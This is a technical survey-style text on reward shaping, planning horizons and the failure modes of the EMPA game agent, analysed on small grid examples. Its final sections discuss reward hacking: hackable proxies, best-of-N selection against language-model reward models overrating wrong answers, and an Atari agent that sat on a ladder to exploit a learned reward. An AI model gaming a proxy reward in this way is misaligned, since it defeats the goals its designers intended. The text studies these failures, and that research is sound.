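In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues took potentials from simplified versions of three Atari games. They removed the enemies, solved the simplified game and used the value of each of its states as the potential of the matching states in the real game. In Q\*Bert, a simple network with this potential matched a standard image-based network after about a quarter as much play. In Venture, where the player needs a long sequence of moves to reach any treasure, the simple network beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In Freeway, where the simplified game was an empty road, it learned faster than the same network without a potential but finished below the image-based one. The simplified version of Venture left out the insides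 of the treasure rooms. The shortest safe route there depends on the monsters, so a potential that ignored them would have misled the agent.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show why making a weak potential larger doesn't fix it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point and the state next to it has a potential of 10. The goal has a potential of zero, so the final step earns 1 − 10 = −9, and the learner's first estimate of the value of reaching the goal is very low. If all estimates start at zero, the potentials have to stay between 0 and 1.

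Müller and Kudenko add the constant $b/(\gamma-1)$ to every potential except those of final states, which adds $b$ to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. The designer can choose $b$ so that steps towards the goal raise the learner's estimates and other steps lower them. Müller and Kudenko tested this on an agent crossing a grid from corner to corner, with $\gamma = 0.95$. For initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, the matching values of $b$ are −0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively. For each initial estimate, only agents with the matching value learned the best route within 250,000 training steps.

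The method worked less well when the agent lost a point at every step. With initial estimates of zero, the formula gives $b = 1$, which lowers each non-final potential by 20. The agent then earns a bonus of about 20 for any ending, including the cut-off after 250 steps. In some of the five training runs the agent succeeded quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time. This problem did not appear in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and also loses a point at each step. Across ten runs for each setting, a shift of 1 gave the best results there.

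A potential that rises too slowly can also penalize progress toward the goal. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and a step raises the potential from 20 to 21, the bonus is 0.95 × 21 − 20 = −0.05. Müller and Kudenko reduce this effect by making the potential grow exponentially.

### Bonuses for curiosity

Researchers also use *intrinsic rewards*, bonuses that the training program generates, often for novelty or surprise. These bonuses usually depend on what the agent has seen before, so they don't fit the form in Ng's theorem. They can also distract the agent. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may stay in front of a screen showing random images.

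Forbes and colleagues developed two methods for converting such bonuses into potential-based form, including a general one called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). After the conversion, the bonuses in an episode add up to an amount that the agent's actions cannot change. They proved that the conversion preserves the optimal policies as long as a bonus doesn't depend on future events. In two small grid tasks, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a suboptimal policy.

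Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tested GRM more widely. They trained agents on five grid maps with three intrinsic rewards: one for visiting rarely seen states, one for acting unpredictably and one for being surprised. They trained each agent with and without GRM, ten times on each map. To have a baseline, they chose maps that an agent could mostly learn without intrinsic rewards.

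GRM had mixed results. On the hardest map, where the agent needed a key to open a door, only agents with the bonus for rare states learned the task. They succeeded in six of ten runs with GRM and four of ten without it, too small a difference to mean much. On a map with two doors that the agent had to open in order, agents with the same bonus succeeded in all ten runs without GRM and in seven of ten with it. On a smaller version of the key map, GRM slowed learning.

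Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how far each trained agent's movements differed from the baseline agent's, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 2 (no overlap). Across four maps and three rewards, GRM brought the agent closer to the baseline in five of the twelve comparisons and took it further away in seven. The average difference was 0.60 with GRM and 0.59 without. These results don't contradict the proof, because an open map has many equally short routes, and the proof concerns the optimal policies, which a training run of limited length may never reach.

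### A planner that stops after H steps

A planner that starts each search from scratch has no stored estimates for experience to correct. It also stops most simulations in the middle of play, where $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ is neither small nor zero. The starting potential is the same for every plan, but $\Phi(s_H)$ depends on where the plan leads, so the potential acts as a score on the *leaves*, the states where simulations stop. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that, conversely, every leaf score has a matching potential-based reward that ranks outcomes identically.

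The effect appears in the diamond game where taking the nearest diamond shuts a gate in front of the other four. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be minus the number of diamonds left. Under the near-first plan, the agent takes the nearest diamond on step 2 and can never win. Under the far-first plan, it walks through the open gate, collects the other four on steps 12, 16, 20 and 24, and returns for the nearest one on step 30, which wins the game and earns 1 point. After four steps, the near-first total is 5 − 4 × 0.9⁴ = 2.38 and the far-first total is 5 − 5 × 0.9⁴ = 1.72.

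| Steps simulated | Near-first: diamonds left | Near-first: total | Far-first: diamonds left | Far-first: total | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.38 | 5 | 1.72 | near-first |
| 12 | 4 | 3.87 | 4 | 3.87 | tie |
| 16 | 4 | 4.26 | 3 | 4.44 | far-first |
| 30 | 4 | 4.83 | 0 | 5.05 | far-first |

Without the potential, a planner that looks four steps ahead gives both plans zero and has to break the tie some other way. Adding the potential makes it prefer the losing plan. The theorem still holds for the endless version of the task, where both plans collect 5 points in bonuses and only the far-first plan gets anything for winning. The four-step search ends before the bonuses become equal and before the win.

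Grześ's rule would remove the error, because he also applies it to the cut-off points in tree search, making the potential zero wherever a simulation stops. But both plans would then earn bonuses of 5 at every horizon and tie again. The term that misleads the planner at the gate would guide it to a diamond if there were no gate, so some researchers keep the term on purpose. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, use potentials to improve planning over short horizons in tasks where the agent can't observe the full state.

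How far would a planner have to look to be safe? Canonaco and colleagues proved that, in tasks with a goal to reach, potentials keep the correct order among policies that reach the goal within $H$ steps. This is little help to a planner that can't see that far. For tasks in general, they give a horizon beyond which the best policy is sure to stay best:

$$H > \log_\gamma \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{second}}}{\Phi_{\max} + R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}$$

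The numerator is the difference in value between the best policy and the next best. In the denominator, $\Phi_{\max}$ is the highest potential, where the lowest is zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. Suppose the potential is the number of diamonds collected, from 0 to 5, the largest reward is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the best policy is better than the next by 0.01, the formula requires 70 steps. This is the worst case, and 16 steps were enough in the gate example. But EMPA's starting budget is only enough to cover every sequence of moves up to four steps long.

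A limited horizon also makes the choice of zero point matter. In the endless task, adding a constant to every potential does not change the ranking of policies. But it can change the ranking when a planner compares plans of different lengths. For example, if there are five diamonds at the start, the potential is minus the number of diamonds left, and $\gamma = 0.9$, a plan that takes one diamond and stops after four steps earns 2.38. If the agent waits for six steps first, the same plan earns 5 − 4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.61. Waiting increases the reward because discounting shrinks the penalty for the diamonds still on the board. If the potential is instead the number of diamonds collected, the short plan earns 0.66 and the delayed one 0.35.

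A better potential reduces all these errors. If the leaf score were each state's true value, a planner that computes every outcome exactly would choose correctly after looking only one step ahead. Planners that sample outcomes make further errors inside the search tree, which a leaf score can't correct well. A leaf score also can't distinguish two equally long routes to the same state, even if one passes a danger that the planner tends to underestimate. Sorg and colleagues argue for designing unrestricted rewards in such cases, which means giving up the guarantee that the best plan stays unchanged.

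### Agents that are still learning the rules

*Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) extended potentials to agents that learn a model of the task and plan with it. One such agent, R-max, assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the best possible outcome, so its planning leads it to explore those actions. A simulated plan stops when it reaches something unfamiliar, because the model can't predict what comes next.

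By Grześ's account, Asmuth and colleagues required the potential never to fall below a state's true value, so that the agent would stay optimistic enough to explore. Grześ traced this requirement to a term they had added by mistake. In his corrected version, the potential must be at least zero in unfamiliar states and exactly zero in familiar end states. It can take any value in other states, because those values cancel out. Only the potentials of unfamiliar states affect where R-max explores next, since its simulations stop there. This makes a potential easier to design, because a rough ordering of unfamiliar states by distance from the goal is enough.

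### What this means for EMPA

Because EMPA ranks individual states, a simulated plan that loops back to an earlier state scores no higher than before, and the penalty for repeated positions may lower its score. EMPA therefore can't gain from circling within a search as the bicycle did.

The agent could still repeat itself from one search to the next. Suppose a game's targets reappear a few steps after the agent hits them, as in CoastRunners. In short-term mode, each hit would end a search, and once the target reappeared, the next search would count hitting it as a subgoal again. The published stopping rule does not prevent this.

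Apart from the penalty for repeated positions, which depends on the path, EMPA ranks plans the same way as a planner that adds up undiscounted changes in the score. The sum is the final score minus the starting score, and every plan in a search has the same starting score. So EMPA's score works like a potential in a planner with a limited horizon, and the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the best plan unchanged.

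In the gate game, a state scores 20 − 0.04 = 19.96 when five diamonds are left and the avatar is beside the nearest one. Taking that diamond raises the score to at least 23.9 on a ten-by-ten board, wherever the other four are. In short-term mode, EMPA would take the diamond and shut the gate.

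## Four ways the score can point at the wrong target

The harm a bad score does depends on what the planner uses it for. EMPA shuts the gate because, in short-term mode, it accepts the first plan that collects a diamond. In long-term mode it would keep looking for a win, and the same score would only slow it down.

### Three uses of the score

The pseudocode that Tsividis and colleagues published uses the score, or the object counts behind it, in three places. They did not test these uses separately, so the analysis below is based on the algorithm itself.

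The planner uses the score to choose which state to explore from next. If the score is bad, the search visits unpromising states early and wastes part of its budget, but with enough budget it can still find a winning plan. The novelty filter makes this less certain, because the search order affects which states the filter keeps, and a bad order can cause it to discard a state that the winning plan needs.

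In short-term mode, the object counts also determine when the search stops. It ends as soon as a simulated step achieves a subgoal, so a larger budget doesn't help.

When the budget runs out, the pseudocode returns the actions that lead to the highest-scoring state. But according to the text and a diagram of the planner's modes, the planner treats the search as a failure, then switches modes or restarts the level with a larger budget. If the pseudocode is right, the agent sometimes acts on the score alone. The pseudocode also counts the starting state as a candidate, so the planner returns an empty plan if no simulated state scores higher.

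A misleading score only slows the search if it is used just to order it, but it determines what the agent does if it is used to end the search or pick the plan. The score can mislead the planner in four ways: it can leave out a wall, leave out a tool that the player needs, reward a move that makes the rest of the task harder or impossible, or measure progress towards the wrong goal.

### A diamond behind a wall

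In this grid, @ is the avatar, D is the last diamond and # is a wall.

```
. . . . . . . . .
. # # # # # . . .
. . . . . # . . .
. . . @ . # . D .
. . . . . # . . .
. # # # # # . . .
. . . . . . . . .
```

Tsividis and colleagues define the goal gradient by the distance between two objects and do not mention walls. Suppose this distance is the number of rows plus columns between the objects, regardless of what is in between. The diamond is then four squares away, and the starting state scores 100 − 4 = 96. The shortest route takes 16 steps, out through the open side of the pocket and around the wall. Each of the first six steps takes the avatar further from the diamond, so the score falls to 90.

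A plain best-first search tries the square beside the wall first, because it scores 97, and then works backwards through the pocket. All twelve squares in the pocket score at least 93. The square just outside the mouth, in the avatar's own row, also scores 93, but the squares above and below that one score 92, so the search explores from all twelve pocket squares before it tries them. It explores from 27 squares in total before it finds the diamond, compared with 16 if the score were perfect.

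Even though the score directs the search straight toward a wall here, it still works better than breadth-first search, which uses no score. Breadth-first search would explore from at least 42 of the 50 open squares, because it also spreads along the dead ends.

EMPA would need more simulated states than these figures suggest. It treats the same square as a new state when the avatar faces a different way, and the avatar can enter most squares from several directions. The search therefore has to explore from at least 36 states before it can continue round the wall. Simulating six actions from each takes at least 216 simulated states, so a short-term search with a budget of 200 ends too soon. The penalty for repeated positions makes no difference, because the novelty filter already discards any state that repeats both the square and the direction.

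According to the pseudocode, the planner would then return a one-step plan to stand against the wall. If the next search also had a budget of 200, the avatar would already be on the best square the search could find, so the plan would be to stay there. According to the mode diagram, the agent recovers. Nothing moves except the avatar, so the agent counts as stuck and switches to long-term mode with a budget of 1,000. This budget is large enough because 27 squares, four directions and six actions give at most 648 simulated states.

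With a larger search budget, the planner can therefore find the detour, at least when the pocket is small. A designer could also measure the distance along open squares, so that every step of the correct route would raise the score, but the planner would then have to compute a path for each state it scores.

### A locked door with the key behind the avatar

Here the avatar is in a corridor with a key (K) at one end and a locked door (D) at the other.

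```
K . . @ . . . . D
```

Suppose the agent knows that it wins by removing the door, which requires a key. The door is five squares away, so the starting state scores 95. Walking up to the locked door raises the score to 99. The key is on the most useful square in the corridor, but walking there lowers the score to 92, the lowest of any square in the corridor.

This again only slows down a plain best-first search. The search tries the squares leading to the door, can't get through, and works back to the key. Once it has the key, every step towards the door is real progress.

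EMPA's novelty filter prevents a single search from finding the plan, even with a larger budget. The filter discards the avatar's return trip with the key, just as it discarded the route to both diamonds in the earlier corridor.

EMPA's special rule for resources solves this by ending the short-term search at the key, so the next search starts with an empty table and a score that points toward the right target. With the published filter, EMPA needs this rule to plan the win in this corridor, although Tsividis and colleagues don't consider it strictly necessary.

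Curiosity also helps. EMPA resets its list of contacts to try whenever the avatar's resources change, because an object might behave differently towards an avatar that carries a key. This gives an agent that bumped into the locked door and learned nothing a reason to touch it again once it has the key. EMPA discovers what the key is for in Zelda this way.

But the resource rule doesn't check whether a resource is useful. In the next corridor, C is a useless coin and D is an unlocked door.

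```
. . C @ . . . D
```

The planner simulates every action from the starting state before it moves on. One of those actions, stepping left, picks up the coin, which is a subgoal, so the short-term search stops. The agent takes that step and then has to walk five squares to the door, for a total of six steps instead of four. If the coin were two squares away, the score would guide the search to the door without the planner ever trying to pick up the coin. The rule causes detours mainly when a useless object is very close or when the real goal is hard to reach.

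This rule counts only the first unit and a full load as subgoals, so it can't keep ending EMPA's searches along a trail of a hundred coins. It also ignores the amounts in between, even when the player needs them. One variant of Zelda requires three keys, and if the avatar can carry exactly three, the second key doesn't count as a subgoal. EMPA still won every level of that variant within 2,000 steps, about as quickly as people did, so the omission can't have mattered much there.

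### Dead ends and interfering subgoals

The agent can recover from a poor plan that leads to a detour or a missing key because the level is still winnable, but it can't recover from a dead end. The grid below is a small version of Sokoban with two boxes (1 and 2) and two holes (A and B). A box that falls into a hole fills it, and the square becomes floor. The avatar can't enter an open hole.

```
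# # # # # # # #
# . 2 . . A . #
# . B . . 1 . #
# . . . . @ . #
# # # # # # # #
```

With two boxes left, each next to a hole, the state scores 50 − 1/4 = 49.75. If the avatar moves up, it pushes box 1 into hole A. This leaves one box, so the count part of the score rises from 50 to 100. The remaining box is one square from the remaining hole, so the new state scores 99.

The level can no longer be solved. Box 2 is against the top wall, so the avatar can only slide it left or right and can't get above it to push it down into hole B.

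The avatar can win in eleven moves from the starting position. It walks round to the right of box 1 and pushes it left into B, then goes to the left of box 2 and pushes it right into A. Halfway through that plan, box 1 is in hole B and box 2 is three squares from its hole. This state scores 97, which is lower than the dead end's score, even though this state is on the way to a win.

In short-term mode, the planner would accept the bad push after simulating one step. In long-term mode, it would keep searching, because storing one of two boxes is not a win, but it would search the dead end first. Once hole A is full, box 2 can be on any of six squares and the avatar on any of the 16 others, and all 96 of those states score at least 95. A plain best-first search would explore from every one of them before trying a different first move. EMPA's filter would reduce that number but might also discard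 part of the eleven-move plan. If the budget ran out before the search found a win, the pseudocode could return the fatal push.

Requiring a real win before accepting a plan is therefore the main protection against dead ends, provided the planner can search far enough to find one. EMPA's other safeguards don't help much:

- The planner never searches past a loss, but a stuck box isn't a loss under the rules. The game simply continues.
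- EMPA plans again when the avatar is not where it expected or a nearby danger has moved unexpectedly. After the bad push, everything is exactly where it predicted.
- Repeated failures in long-term mode make the agent restart the level, which does undo the push. But Tsividis and colleagues do not specify which mode the planner uses after a restart. If it goes back to short-term mode, the same score leads it to the same push.

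Several of EMPA's test games have traps of this kind. In one variant of Sokoban, the player can push dirt into the holes, and filling certain holes makes the level unwinnable. In a variant of Watergame, the player clears a path by pushing dirt onto water and has to destroy some of the dirt with boulders to make room, but destroying the wrong pieces makes the level unwinnable. A variant of Bait has cannons that shoot dirt into holes, and filling the wrong holes can make it impossible to get rid of certain boxes.

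EMPA's formulas don't detect the mistake in these games. In the Sokoban variant, the score depends on how many boxes are left and how close the nearest one is to a hole. It doesn't compare the number of boxes with the number of holes, so two boxes with one hole can score the same as two boxes with two. The formulas may even reward the mistake, because EMPA tries removing every object of a class to see whether that wins the game. Until EMPA has seen every hole filled without a win, filling one of two holes with dirt raises the count score by 50 points, just as storing one of two boxes does.

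In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) name boxes stuck in corners as one of the difficulties of Sokoban, a game they chose partly because EMPA had played it poorly. Object counts alone don't provide a test for stuck boxes. A designer can add one, as later systems do, but it has to be written or learned for that game.

The agent reaches a dead end in the Sokoban grid because achieving one subgoal makes the next one impossible. Subgoals are *serialisable* if an agent can achieve them one after another, in at least one order, without undoing any that it has already achieved. Splitting a task into short searches can work only if its subgoals are serialisable.

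The two boxes in the grid meet this condition because the agent can store them in either order. EMPA can still fail because its subgoal is only "one box fewer", and putting a box in the wrong hole also achieves that. A planner that accepts the first way it finds to achieve a subgoal needs a stronger condition, that every way of achieving the subgoal leaves the rest of the task possible. The diamond game without a gate meets this stronger condition.

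In Chase, another of EMPA's games, subgoals interfere with each other without making the level impossible. The player has to catch all the fleeing birds by touching them, and each caught bird turns into a carcass. If another bird touches the carcass, it becomes a predator that can kill the player. Each catch therefore lowers the count of birds but leaves a carcass that makes the next catch more dangerous.

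Mehta's bachelor's thesis, *Sketches and IW(1) exploration in Atari Games* (2026), discusses Serialized Iterated Width, a planner with the same weakness. It uses a novelty filter like EMPA's to find a state in which one more subgoal holds, then repeats the search from that state. Drawing on earlier work, Mehta reports that this fails when subgoals interfere, and that the planner can't go back once it has adopted a state, even if the state is a dead end. EMPA's short-term mode commits in much the same way, except that the agent has already made the moves in the real game.

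Mehta tested a modified version on the Atari game Adventure, where the player has to recover a chalice and the only positive reward comes at the end. The avatar can carry only one item and drops it when touching another. "Hold the key" and "hold the sword" therefore can't both be true at once, and a planner rewarded for each pickup could swap the two items indefinitely.

To avoid this, Mehta wrote 24 rules by hand, each giving a condition and the subgoal to pursue when it holds. The avatar picks up the sword, dropping the first key, and kills two dragons. It then swaps the sword for the black key and heads into a maze. Dropping the sword does no harm by then, because the dragons stay dead.

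Without the rules, the planner wandered between rooms and reached one or two subgoals. With them, it killed both dragons, took the black key and entered the maze, but got stuck where it needed only three moves, one right and two up. It got stuck because the novelty filter described the screen in tiles of 10 by 15 pixels, while the avatar measures 4 by 8 and has the same colour as the maze walls, so some of the necessary moves did not register as new. After Mehta loosened the filter and let the planner try more actions from states that looked unchanged, the avatar got about halfway through the maze. A larger simulation budget would not have helped, since the planner never used more than 0.25% of the one it had.

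One subgoal was also too loose. The avatar needed to hold the key above itself to open the black castle, but the subgoal counted as achieved with the key in any position. Mehta had to add the position to the subgoal. The planner had achieved the subgoal in a way that blocked the next one, which is the same kind of mistake EMPA would make with the box and hole A.

These results come from a single run per setting in one game. The rules apply in a fixed sequence, each at most once, so together they amount to a route. The experiment shows that a planner can make progress without a reward if somebody else works out the order of the subgoals, but it isn't evidence that a planner could work out the order itself.

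### Pursuing the wrong winning condition

So far, the agent has known how to win, but EMPA usually has to start without that knowledge. Its planner pursues all suspected winning conditions at once and adds up their scores, so the score for a false condition can cancel out the score for a true one.

In Survive Zombies, where the player only has to survive for 500 steps, eating honey gives temporary protection from zombies. Eating it also reduces the honey left on the board, so EMPA may treat having none left as a possible win condition. Here is a corridor with a zombie (Z) and one piece of honey (H).

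```
Z . H . . @
```

The suspected winning condition contributes 100 − 3 = 97, because the honey is three squares away. The losing condition, in which the zombie kills the avatar, contributes −100 + 5 = −95, so the total is 2. If the avatar steps left, the honey term rises by 1 and the zombie term falls by 1, so the total stays at 2, and the same happens on the next step. Without the false winning condition, each of those steps would lower the score, and the search would favor keeping the avatar away from the zombie.

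Long-term mode does not prevent this failure, because it requires only a suspected win and so accepts a plan to eat the last piece of honey. In the earlier failures, the planner accepts plans that fall short of winning, which a strict goal test would prevent. Here the goal test itself is wrong. The planner will still reject a plan if the zombie kills the avatar in the simulation, but it simulates only one possible set of movements.

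Honey is useful, so this mistake might help the agent. In Surprise, the player has to collect red apples, and touching a cage releases a Tasmanian devil that wanders around. If touching a cage also removes it from the board, EMPA has reason to open every cage to see whether doing so wins the game. In one variant, the player can't walk through the devils, and releasing them makes the level much harder.

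EMPA can rule out a false condition only by meeting it, for example when the last piece of honey disappears and the game goes on. The agent usually loses a few steps or a life this way, which is a reasonable trade for learning the rules. This works less well for objects that keep coming back. New honey appears whenever a bee meets a zombie, so the agent may never see the count reach zero.

Tsividis and colleagues note that games almost always have exactly one winning condition, but that EMPA does not take this into account. After winning once, it may keep testing other possible winning conditions, while people tend to repeat what worked. This can help in Explore/Exploit, where collecting all the gems of any one colour wins, because a different colour may be quicker to collect on the next level.

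EMPA can't discover a condition it has no way to express, no matter how much it tests. For at least five of the 90 games (Survive Zombies, MyAliens, Avoidgeorge, Jaws and a variant of Jaws), the only winning condition described is surviving for 500 steps. Tsividis and colleagues say that conditions based on counts reaching zero cover almost all games and that they could easily extend the agent to other conditions. They describe no special treatment for survival games.

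The agent can still win survival games, largely through its fallback behaviour. When short-term planning fails in a game with moving objects, EMPA usually stalls with a short plan that doesn't lose. Repeating that for 500 steps is a good survival strategy. But two similar deaths make the agent switch to long-term mode, where it looks for a win that object counts can't describe. If it fails more than once from the same state, it restarts the level and loses the steps it has survived.

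Adding the correct condition to EMPA's list would not be enough. The search simulates six actions at every step, so finding a win 500 steps away would take about 3,000 simulated states even if it never took a wrong turn. That is three times the starting budget for long-term planning. The designers would also need a score that rises with each step survived, so that the planner would favor longer survival before its search reached the end of the game.

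## What more search does to an imperfect reward

A larger search budget would eliminate some of EMPA's failures, such as its trouble finding a way around a wall. It could make others worse, depending on what the planner accepts as the result of a search.

A planner that stops only at a win can't act on a misleading score, so at worst the score wastes its search budget. If the simulator is exact, the test for a win is correct, and the planner keeps every new state, then a larger budget can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse.

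Other planners return the highest-scoring state they have found. A larger budget gives them more states to choose from, so the score of the chosen state can only rise, but its true value may fall. EMPA's pseudocode returns the highest-scoring state when the budget runs out before the search finds a win.

The effect of extra search also depends on how the planner uses it. In the gate game, looking 16 steps ahead instead of 4 corrected the choice, because the longer simulations showed what the agent would go on to collect under each plan. Comparing more plans of the same length provides no such correction and gives the planner more plans to misjudge.

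### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top score averages about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58.

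The average true value of a plan with a given score is

$$E[\text{value} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{value}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{value}}^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}\times \text{score}$$

Both variances are 1, so on average the chosen plan's true value is half its score, or about 2.29. The plan is still much better than an average one, and better than the plan the same method would pick from only 100.

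More selection does harm only if the errors follow a different pattern. Suppose one plan in 1,000 leads to a dead end that scores 10 but has a true value of −3.

| Plans compared | Top score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, with dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

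With dead ends, the true value peaks at about 1.37 when the planner compares around 60 plans. With 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a dead end, and the planner always picks a dead end if there is one. A designer who tested the score on 100 random plans would find no dead ends nine times out of ten.

Picking the plan with the top score does worse on average than picking one at random only if large errors tend to occur on bad plans, as they do with dead ends. If the errors are independent of the plans' true values, picking the top score is never worse on average than picking at random, however large the errors are. But when extreme errors are common enough, the top score mostly reflects luck, and the benefit of searching fades towards zero.

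Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed a less extreme case. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and a reward model, which is a network trained to rate answers, picks one. This is *best-of-N* selection. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and then fails. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

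$$n^\star = \exp\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2\right]$$

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers is 1.5 instead, it happens at about seven. As $n$ grows, the standard deviations come to matter more than the means. Other combinations produce steady improvement, steady decline, or a decline followed by improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four possibilities.

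The standard deviation of the errors is enough to limit how overrated a chosen plan can be. Bakshi and Bose (2026) proved in *Goodhart in the Planner* that the highest-scoring of $N$ plans may be overrated by as much as $\sqrt{N-1}$ times that standard deviation. With 1,000 plans and the normal scores above, that is 31.6 points, far more than the top score of 4.58, so choosing the top plan guarantees no gain. Choosing at random from the top tenth guarantees no gain either, since those plans score 2.48 on average and may be overrated by an average of 3. Choosing at random from the top half guarantees a small average gain of 0.13, because the average score is 1.13 and the average overrating is at most 1.

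### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise definition of a proxy that can mislead an optimiser. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

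Here $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy can ignore some differences.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because leaving out one room can create ties but can't reverse a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

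Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that pick actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or rank them all equal. But if the agent chooses from a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

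The diamond game shows the difference. Suppose the proxy is the number of diamonds collected by the end of the game. If the game has no randomness and the planner compares complete sequences of moves, the proxy is unhackable, because only a win collects all five diamonds. It becomes hackable if the planner also compares the two policies from earlier, one that always collects four diamonds and then dies and one that wins half the time and otherwise dies with none. They average 4 and 2.5 diamonds, so the policy that never wins scores higher. The proxy is also hackable in the gate game if the planner compares unfinished plans, because taking the nearest diamond raises the count but makes the game unwinnable.

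Under the definition, a proxy is hackable whether it has one obscure reversal or thousands, so the label doesn't indicate how likely hacking is. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice.

### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a small model in which a modest reward for partial progress leads to the worst possible behaviour. The model has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a true reward of 0. Choosing "move" there takes it to an instrumental state with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. The instrumental state has a reward of −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal. The goal has a large reward, $M$, and leads back to the common state. The process never ends, and the agent tries to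 maximise its average reward per step.

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1/100. If an agent always moves, it waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step in each of the other two. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points. Suppose the designer uses a proxy that gives the instrumental state $M/20 = 5$ points instead of −1.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
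|---|---|---|
| Always move | 105/102 = 1.03 | 99/102 = 0.97 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 5 | −1 |

Staying in the instrumental state forever is the best policy under the proxy, but it earns the lowest possible true reward. Marklund and colleagues proved a more general version for proxies that mix a state's reward with its *value*, which includes the rewards that should follow. However small the share of value, staying is optimal under the proxy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

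The result depends on the assumptions that the agent can reach the high-reward state only rarely and that it can remain in a state that leads there but itself has a low reward. If the wait averaged 10 steps instead of 100, always moving would earn 105/12 = 8.75 proxy points per step, and the same faulty proxy would do no harm. With a bonus of $M/20$, staying is better only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/19.

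For an agent to get stuck in an instrumental state, the proxy must also reward it on every step it spends there. A potential function would reward the agent for entering the state but not for staying. Using a state's value directly as the reward can therefore be disastrous, even though it is an ideal potential.

In this model, looking further ahead can cause the failure. Suppose a planner in the instrumental state makes a new plan after every step and adds up the proxy rewards of the states it will enter. Looking one step ahead, it compares 100 points for moving with 5 for staying, and moves. Looking two steps ahead, it can move now for 100 + 0 points, or stay once and then move for 5 + 100. It stays, then faces the same choice on the next step and stays again. The one-step planner earns 0.97 points of true reward per step, while the two-step planner ends up earning −1.

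Marklund and colleagues point to a similar failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was higher near the key, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Within a single search, EMPA would gain nothing by staying in place, because it doesn't add up rewards.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), later showed that limited optimisation can succeed where full optimisation fails. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and fully maximises a proxy. Under their assumptions, this agent does badly unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But even with little information, some proxy, optimised to some weaker level, beats a baseline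 policy chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't show the designer how to find the right level. The main result for full optimisation also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one outcome from another. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but only if all the outcomes in a group have the same reward.

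### When errors are harmless or helpful

Some errors in a reward do no damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied *policy gradient* training, which gradually makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score above its current average. The training signal from an output is proportional to how often the model already produces it, so a wrong score for a very rare output has almost no effect over a limited period of training.

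Some reward errors even help training. If a model often produces mediocre outputs and seldom produces excellent ones, training can make the mediocre ones more common and then stall for a long time. Scoring mediocre outputs too low steers the model away from them. For the same reason, giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the model is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified model with a single input and exact gradients, then found related effects in experiments with language models.

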